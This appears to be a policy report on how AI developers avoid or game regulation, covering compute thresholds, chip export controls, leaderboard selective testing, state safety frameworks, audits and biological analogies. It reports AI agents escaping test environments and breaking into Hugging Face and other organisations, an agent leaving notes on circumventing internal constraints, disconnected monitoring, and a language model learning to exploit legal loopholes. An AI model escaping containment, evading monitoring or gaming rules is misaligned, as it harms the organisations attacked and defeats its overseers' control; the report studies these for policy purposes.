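Every compute threshold needs rules about which computation counts towards a model's total. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend counting everything a developer uses in a project, including failed versions and the training of any teacher model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, prefers to count only the training run that produced the final model. Casper and colleagues warn that this would let developers move much of their work into activities that don't count.

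The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to develop its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of the R1 model that served as a teacher. DeepSeek wasn't trying to escape a legal threshold, but a law that accepted such narrow accounting would encourage other developers to use it to stay below one.

Casper and colleagues would allow two exclusions from the computation counted towards a threshold. Developers would not have to count others' freely available models and data, since the computation used to make them is often unknown and everyone has access to the results. But a company could abuse this by publishing a half-finished model and then starting a "new" project from it, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer had released in roughly the previous six months. The other exclusion covers work done only to reduce risks to society,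 so that a threshold does not discourage safety work. Developers would have to justify this exclusion in an itemised report, because work presented as safety research may also make a model more capable.

They also recommend separate thresholds for money and computation. Data written by people is expensive but requires almost no computation, while machine-generated data is cheap but requires a lot. A developer could stay below a single threshold by switching from one kind of data to the other, but would find it harder to stay below both.

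### Whether the thresholds are worth repairing

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, argues that such repairs cannot solve the basic problem. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule that applies above a certain size works against their usual incentives. AI developers, however, try to reduce computation because it costs money, whether or not a law gives them another reason. A fixed threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models, and will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. If regulators keep raising the threshold, they will supervise only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less computation.

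*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Pistillo co-wrote, defends the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, while accepting that computation is an imprecise measure of danger. Few other measures are available before training starts, and regulators can check computation afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. The article recommends updating the threshold as technology changes.

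Compute thresholds need considerable updating because algorithms improve. The article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, developers could match a given model with a tenth of the computation after about two and a half years. A model that initially needed slightly more than 10²⁶ operations would then need only about 10²⁵, so its developer could fall below California's threshold without intending to avoid the law.

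The critics are therefore right that a fixed threshold will not correspond to the same level of ability for long. This objection is weaker against the EU Act, because the Commission can change the threshold and designate a model that falls below it. These powers help only if the Commission learns about such a model and acts in time.

### What companies have done

There is no documented case of a developer distilling or shrinking a model to escape a compute threshold. The clearest evidence of companies designing around a limit concerns the chips that train and run AI models.

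In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on computing power and a limit on how quickly they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. DeepSeek later used H800s to train its V3 model.

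In October 2023, the Commerce Department stopped using the speed of data exchange as a test and instead limited total computing power and computing power relative to chip size. The A800 and H800 now needed export licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory. The new limits did not cover memory speed, which is important for running a trained model.

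In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit, her department would restrict it the next day. The H20 nevertheless needed no licence until April 2025, when the government began requiring one for it and for chips with similar memory or data-exchange speeds.

This sequence fits Kane's account of timing. Nvidia responded to the first rule in about a month, and the government took almost a year to restrict the A800. But each redesign also reduced the chip's capability. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, so the second set of limits achieved part of its purpose even though Nvidia's chip stayed below them.

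Later changes had more to do with trade policy than with loopholes. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for the far more powerful H200 case by case.

Companies have also changed where they offer AI. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This kept the products outside EU rules for a time, but the companies also gave up European customers. A delay can also put pressure on regulators, so a delay alone doesn't show whether a company wants to avoid a rule, change it or gain time to comply.

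### Whether the EU's research exemption covers escaped agents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute about the limits of the EU Act. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

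The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A broader exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes that this second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that "putting into service" means first using a system for its intended purpose.

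That definition supports lawyers who doubt the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly excludes development and testing, and that it would be a stretch to say an escaped agent had entered service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions.

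The rule on real-world tests does not settle the matter, because neither company is known to have planned a test on the organisations that its agent attacked. People familiar with the case suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as failures to assess risk during internal research. That argument would focus on whether the developer had prepared for an escape, rather than on the escape itself.

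Both readings have drawbacks. If the exemption covers everything that happens during testing, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without the duties that would apply after release. If a developer instead loses the exemption whenever a test goes wrong, it might run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic described its work as testing to avoid the Act, so the incidents are evidence of a possible gap in the law rather than of regulatory arbitrage.

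The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Bloomberg it was still assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds that they broke the Act, it can fine them up to 3% of their annual sales.

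## How AI developers can satisfy a rule without meeting its purpose

A developer that cannot avoid a law may still comply with little effort through compliance gaming, which means satisfying the measured terms of a rule while defeating its purpose. Regulators can seldom observe directly whether a model is safe, so they ask for something they can check, such as a test result, a published safety plan or an auditor's report.

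Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. Better models tend to score higher on a test when nothing depends on the result. But if sales or permission to release a model depend on the score, a developer looks for the easiest way to raise it, which may not be to improve the model.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

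The best-documented example in AI involves a leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, rather than a law. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its results and its opponents' strength.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies privately tested many unnamed versions of a model, then published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

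Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *N* scores exceeds the mean, on average, by σ times a number that grows slowly with *N*. The table shows the expected gain in points.

| Versions tested | Multiple of σ | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
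| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 19 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 | 61 |

Singh and colleagues tried this by entering one model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance, as Arena, the leaderboard's operator, pointed out. But a company that can discard the lower score can use that chance variation to get a higher rank. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

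The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points (σ of about 27). Arena calculated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes (σ of about 5). Arena's figure counts only luck, which matters less as new votes come in. Versions can also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing a version they like more. Arena considers that advantage legitimate because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

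That defence works only if voters reward what users need. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a report that Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, slightly different from the one available to users.

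A developer can also train a model for the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a language model, so the result may not apply to human votes. The experiment also does not establish that any company trained its models this way.

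Arena also replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. Some of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how often its models appeared there. That is a reason to read the study with care, but Arena does not deny that companies test privately. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

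Selective reporting could distort safety tests in the same way. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a test each time its developer runs it. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer that published only the pass would mislead readers, even though the result was real. No developer is known to have done this, and it might break California's ban on misleading safety statements.

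### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Promises in the framework are legally binding. A developer that breaks one can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

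The law says which topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a developer decides:

- what level of dangerous ability requires extra precautions, and what those precautions are
- how it uses outside experts to assess risks
- when it will update the framework
- how much a model must change before the developer has to publish a new report on it.

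A developer can also revise its promises. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define this term. A developer therefore takes less legal risk if its promises are vague or modest than if they are precise and demanding. It could also weaken a promise that a new model was about to break, but it would have to justify a material change publicly, and critics could compare the two versions.

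California's SB 53 lets AI companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. The reason, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting to regulate could leave serious risks unaddressed. The report also recommends that government verify what companies disclose, and finds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

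New York's RAISE Act has the same basic design. As Davis Polk explains, large developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and must justify material changes. Kodama and Chen say New York requires more detail than California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state has also created an office that can make further rules, so officials could later leave developers less to decide for themselves.

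Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut the act's maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such company's revenue for the year. Several violations could cost more, and a public finding of dishonesty might hurt a company more than the fine.

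### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and so breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated as posing a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the group, the framework required special safeguards for such a model, for example to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI had released it without them.

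OpenAI denied this. Nolan reports that the company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

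Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure how independently the model could work, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI has said it has no definitive test of this ability and relies on substitutes.

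The allegation remains unproven. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating, and Wilson Sonsini notes that only that office can seek civil penalties under SB 53. OpenAI gave its own model the higher risk rating and published its interpretation at release, which is evidence of good faith. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted an unclear part of it to allow the release, and ran the tests that the interpretation depended on. An outside regulator with a clearly worded rule would have left less to argue about.

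### Incidents that no one had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Kodama and Chen list these as deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Developers have 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give developers 72 hours to report.

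When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its first AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

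OpenAI disclosed the break-in although SB 53 did not require it to, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes. This suggests the fault was in the rule rather than in the companies' compliance. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

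These steps put a burden on the company, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than a statement would be. OpenAI may have had other motives too. It did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that a stricter law could protect its lead by hindering competitors. A company can want both safety and an advantage, so the proposal is best judged on its content. The current reporting duty starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models less closely will have less to report. The proposal would fix this weakness.

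In a letter in August, state attorneys general (2026) later alleged a wider gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. They cited reports that one agent had left notes explaining how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints, and that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. Employees reportedly struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. The attorneys general said OpenAI may have broken state and federal law.

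California served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These are still allegations, but the lawsuit could produce the first detailed public evidence of how one developer's practices compared with its promises.

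All of this evidence concerns one unusually scrutinised company, so it cannot show how well developers in general follow their frameworks. Akerman, a law firm, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether developers comply, so outsiders depend on leaks, accidents and employees willing to talk. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but New York's law does not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

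### Auditors whom the developer hires

Illinois has gone further than the other two states. Its SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify material departures from the law (Cooley, 2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents that the public cannot.

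The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from buying a favourable report outright, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again the next year, and a developer looking for an easy audit could choose a firm with a lenient reputation. Nobody can know yet whether this will happen, since the first audits are more than a year away.

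Companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms check the figures against shared rules. An AI auditor will partly be checking a developer against a framework the developer wrote, so a careful and honest auditor could confirm that the developer had kept all its promises even if the promises were weak.

The public will learn little about what an auditor finds. The developer must publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. A developer could leave an embarrassing finding out of the summary, but it would know that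 the full report still existed and that an investigator might obtain it in a lawsuit.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, provides for government-licensed independent verification organisations, according to the bill's text published by Rep. Trahan's office. If the government could withhold or withdraw a licence, a verifier would have a reason to be strict even with a client that preferred leniency.

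#### The White House accord

Auditors may start work sooner under the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates at first. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by the end of the month.

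By 31 January 2027, each company is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before any audit has taken place. Early hiring could equally be a sincere first step, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works before judging its controls. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. If it does, the terms of the audits will matter more than the hiring date, especially who can dismiss an auditor and who can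 read the full report.

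## Which lessons carry over from biology to AI regulation, and which do not

Developers who look for lenient auditors and officials who tighten the rules in response resemble the two sides of an arms race. That doesn't show that results about genes and tumours apply to companies. Those results depend on assumptions about how cheats and suppressors arise and spread, and some of them are false for companies and governments.

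### Published comparisons

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats a person or firm as the counterpart of a gene or cell, and laws and norms as the counterpart of the networks that control which genes are active. Sets of rules also compete in this model, and a set becomes more common among organisations if its benefits, minus the cost of running it, are above average. Harré adds that AI agents can adapt within milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and institutions months or years.

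One of Harré's cases is a scheduling algorithm at Amazon that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy, but absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system.

Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, compare cancer to an economic externality, a cost that one party imposes on another without agreement. On their theory, a cell becomes cancerous when it loses contact with the signals that keep it working on the body's large structures, and then pursues only its own small-scale goals. They propose making AI systems take account of a wider range of effects, possibly through markets. Unlike the cheating account of cancer, this theory gives little reason to expect an arms race, because a cell can lose contact with its neighbours without any history of selection.

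An interviewer for Prosocial World (2020) described the five forms of cooperation among cells as biological equivalents of laws, norms and systems of government. Athena Aktipis, the cancer researcher interviewed, is more cautious in a later 80,000 Hours podcast, *Athena Aktipis on why cancer is actually one of the fundamental phenomena*. Aktipis points out that natural selection has shaped bodies as units but has acted much less on human societies as wholes. People also plan ahead and design their own institutions.

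Other writers compare AI systems, rather than the companies that make them, with evolving organisms. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

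The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection doesn't by itself make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on what people select for and who controls reproduction. *The Selfish Machine* makes a similar objection to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Müller and colleagues answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeders can go wrong, because they judge complex systems by their behaviour and can miss rare, catastrophic failures. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is.

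That debate has little bearing on legal loopholes, which companies find mostly by planning. None of these works tests whether developers and regulators behave like a driver and its suppressor. Harré's model partly covers two of the four lessons below, those on the cost of enforcement and on layers of control. The other two extend biological results to regulation in ways not proposed in the original studies.

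### How long a loophole stays open

In Scott and West's formula, the share of time a trait is distorted equals the delay before a suppressor arises divided by the interval between new distorters. If loopholes followed the same formula, and a new one appeared every 24 months and took officials 12 months to close, a loophole would be open half the time. Halving the delay would reduce this to a quarter.

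The formula assumes that new distorters arise at the same rate whether or not a suppressor has stopped the last one. That is reasonable for mutations, but a company with a working loophole has little reason to look for another until officials close it. If the company then needs a time *s* to find a new loophole, and officials take a time *d* to close that one, a loophole is open for a share

*d* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

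of the time. Faster closure helps less in this case, as the table shows.

| When a new loophole appears | Share of time open, 12-month delay | Share of time open, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every 24 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months after each closure | 50% | 33% |
| 1 month after each closure | 92% | 86% |

The US controls on chip exports were close to the bottom row, since Nvidia redesigned its chip in about a month and the government took almost a year to respond. If the government had closed the gap in half the time, the share of time it was open would hardly have changed, but Nvidia would have had to redesign its chips more often, and each redesign made them less capable.

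Several loopholes can also be open at once, so closing one quickly would leave the others available. US drug patents are an example. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a drug's original maker could repeatedly delay a cheaper copy by suing over patents. In 2003 Congress limited the maker to one 30-month delay per copy. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law could apply when a maker paid a rival to stay off the market. Bills against other delaying tactics had not passed in 2026.

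AI could shorten the search for new loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a fairly small language model to earn points in simulations of 32 real sets of rules as they stood before later amendments. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its strategies exploited 61% of those that the amendments had closed. Without the extra training, the same model found 54% when it produced the same number of answers. The model may already have read about these loopholes, so the result is better evidence that AI makes known loopholes easy to find than that it can invent new ones.

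In five longer runs, the researchers added a fix after each successful exploit. The model reached its best scores early in most runs but kept finding loopholes for all 100 rounds. Many fixes addressed the wording of a strategy rather than how it worked, so the model could reword it and use it again. If real companies do the same, officials will gain more by removing the underlying opportunity than by issuing narrow fixes faster.

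### When enforcement costs more than the harm

A suppressor spreads only if it lowers fitness less than the distorter does, so mild distorters can persist. By analogy, small violations of the law should persist where stopping them costs more than the harm they do. Harré's model has a similar condition, in which the cost of a rule includes monitoring, penalties, coordination and updates.

The biological condition works because the animal that carries the suppressor also suffers the distortion, so selection acts on both losses together. A regulator pays for enforcement from its own budget, while most of the harm falls on other people. It may ignore a serious violation because it lacks staff, or pursue a minor one that has attracted publicity. A legislature can also choose to enforce a right even when enforcement costs more than the measurable harm.

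Some laws deliberately tolerate small cases. California and New York, for example, reserve their strictest duties for large developers. The lesson therefore describes a sensible policy but does not reliably predict which violations will persist.

Tolerated violations may also develop differently. Mild distorters tend to become stronger until a suppressor can spread, but a company can estimate the level of violation that would make officials act and stay just below it for years.

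Escalating penalties can remove the incentive to keep breaking rules. Harré illustrates this with a game in which two players each serve one year in prison if both cooperate, but a player who cheats a cooperator serves none. The penalty for cheating is λ years multiplied by the player's number of offences. Cheating a cooperator becomes worse for the player than cooperating once the penalty exceeds one year, which happens at the third offence if λ is 0.4.

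This result assumes that someone detects every offence and that the penalty can keep growing. Fines under New York's RAISE Act stop rising at $3 million per violation. If fines were the only loss, a violation that saved a developer $5 million would remain profitable however often the developer repeated it.

The 80,000 Hours interview also compares adaptive therapy with police who tolerate a gang's drug trade but punish its violence. Resistant cells are often at a disadvantage without the drug, whereas a company that has paid for a legal workaround may lose nothing by keeping it when enforcement relaxes, so there is less reason to expect law-abiding rivals to displace the company.

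### Several controls or one

A tumour has to get past p53, competing neighbours and T cells. If a cell lineage had an independent one-in-ten chance of escaping each control, its chance of escaping all three would be one in a thousand.

Several writers recommend layers of control for AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes spreading oversight among developers, organisations that use AI, regulators and the public. *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety* compares the many safeguards on human behaviour, from genes and upbringing to law enforcement, with possible safeguards on AI.

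The benefit depends on the controls being independent. Even in cells, many warning signals pass through p53, so losing it can disable several responses at once. Aktipis suggests that a cell needs to combine its information somewhere to tell, for instance, whether it is healing a wound or becoming a tumour.

AI regulation has a similar weak point if each check relies on the developer's own tests. Suppose an auditor, a state official and a board committee would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, but the test results they share are misleading one time in twenty. If misleading results fool all three, they will all miss the danger about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their checks were independent. A fourth check that used the same results would barely reduce that risk.

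Companies can also plan one change that avoids several rules, whereas a tumour usually has to acquire separate changes. Each additional control may still make avoidance more expensive, even if it doesn't reduce the chance of escape tenfold.

How a law combines its tests matters as much as how many it has. The 2022 chip controls covered only chips that exceeded two limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by getting a chip below either one. It would have had to get below both if exceeding either limit had been enough. California's strictest duties have the same weakness, because they apply only to developers that exceed both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold.

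The evidence that layered regulation works is fairly weak. Harré's main example is automated trading, where firms limit their own risks, exchanges can halt trading and regulators oversee both. Harré also says that trading firms with transparent oversight have fewer sudden crashes, but the passage quoted in support proposes stricter oversight and does not compare crash rates.

### Controls that are too broad

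A defence that recognises a wide range of targets can damage the body it protects, as when piRNAs silence a useful gene. Killing a cell also has a downside, as Aktipis notes, so cells often try to repair damaged DNA first.

Broad AI rules can have similar effects. Counting all fine-tuning towards a compute threshold could burden people who make only small changes to a model. Ending the EU's research exemption whenever a test went wrong could reduce safety by discouraging tests. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* favours "bounded development" over total suppression or unlimited autonomy, though this leaves open where the bounds should be.

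Natural selection partly corrects an overactive defence, because animals that silence their own useful genes leave fewer offspring, but nothing similar automatically corrects a law. Officials often learn that a rule is too broad from the companies it restricts, and those companies benefit from exaggerating the harm. When Meta and Apple delayed AI models in Europe, for example, their reasons were hard to judge. Biology is therefore useful as a warning that controls can be too broad, but less useful for deciding how broad they should be.

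A society also has reasons for restraint that a body lacks. Aktipis notes that some rules exist to exploit people, and that breaking them can be right. People have interests that count for their own sake, so a government should not treat them as a body treats its cells.

### Which differences favour the regulator

Most of the differences between biology and regulation can help either side.

| Difference from biology | How it helps developers | How it helps regulators |
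|---|---|---|
| People can foresee consequences | They can plan around a rule before it takes effect | They can look for loopholes in a draft |
| Companies can lobby | They can weaken a rule or create an exemption | Officials can learn about technical mistakes |
| Regulators don't multiply by succeeding | An effective agency may still lose its funding | An agency can pursue benefits that take years to appear |
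| There are few leading developers | Each has money, expertise and political influence | Officials can examine each one individually |
| Lawmakers can change laws on purpose | Companies can seek a repeal | Lawmakers don't have to wait for a lucky mutation |

The last difference favours regulators most. In some butterfly populations, a suppressor took about a century to appear, but a legislature can respond to a problem as soon as it recognises one. It can also adopt a design already used elsewhere, as New York did with its RAISE Act.

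Regulators and companies can both use foresight, and the advantage goes to whichever side uses it better. Liu and colleagues suggest using AI to search for loopholes before a rule takes effect, with human experts checking the results. A regulator that did this could close some gaps before any company exploited them, whereas selection cannot favour a suppressor for protecting against an element that has not yet appeared. But companies can run similar searches, and they know more about their own plans.

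Lobbying mainly favours developers. A company can help write the rule that will govern it, whereas a driver cannot influence which suppressor mutations occur. This influence is stronger when there are few developers, because a government may be reluctant to lose any of them. Having few developers also makes close supervision practical. The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic individually about their escaped agents, although it would still have to check the answers.

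A formula for averages also predicts poorly when there are so few developers, because one company's decision to disclose an incident or leave a market can change the outcome, which one fly's mating success rarely does.

### Detailed rules, broad duties and liability

A detailed rule, such as a compute threshold, states in advance what a company must do or when a duty applies. Under a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care, a regulator or court judges the company's conduct later. Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes.

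A rule can achieve part of its purpose even when companies game it, as the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China show. Some critics argue that companies will always game detailed rules, because lawmakers have to publish the wording, companies can study it in private, and every amendment may add another gap. The simulations by Liu and colleagues support this concern.

Clear rules are also easier to apply than broad duties. A company can tell whether a numerical threshold applies to it, and an inspector can check the number without deciding what counts as reasonable. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a reproducible way to decide when an AI system can evolve enough to require special controls. Without measurable thresholds, they say, the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be difficult to use in law.

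A broad legal duty can cover a trick that nobody foresaw. In tax law, for example, many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule that can cancel the benefit of an arrangement designed mainly to avoid tax. But honest companies may not know what such a duty requires until a court decides. Courts are slow, and they could fall further behind if AI helped many companies produce plausible legal arguments cheaply.

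Vague wording can also help a developer if nobody independent interprets it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. A broad duty needs a regulator or court with enough expertise and access to the developer's records to reject a convenient interpretation.

Liability spares regulators from specifying every precaution and makes the developer bear some of the harm that Lyons and colleagues would call an externality. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 million. A developer worth $1 billion would expect to lose at most $10 million, so liability alone would give it too little reason to spend $50 million to prevent the accident. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the damage, and compensation cannot undo a death.

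Because these approaches fail in different ways, a law can use one to cover another's weakness. A threshold can identify the developers most likely to need supervision, while a broad duty requires them to deal with risks that lawmakers did not list. Liability gives them another reason to take care, especially when they could afford to pay for the damage. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate models below its compute threshold for stricter duties, so a developer cannot be sure of escaping those duties by staying just under the threshold.
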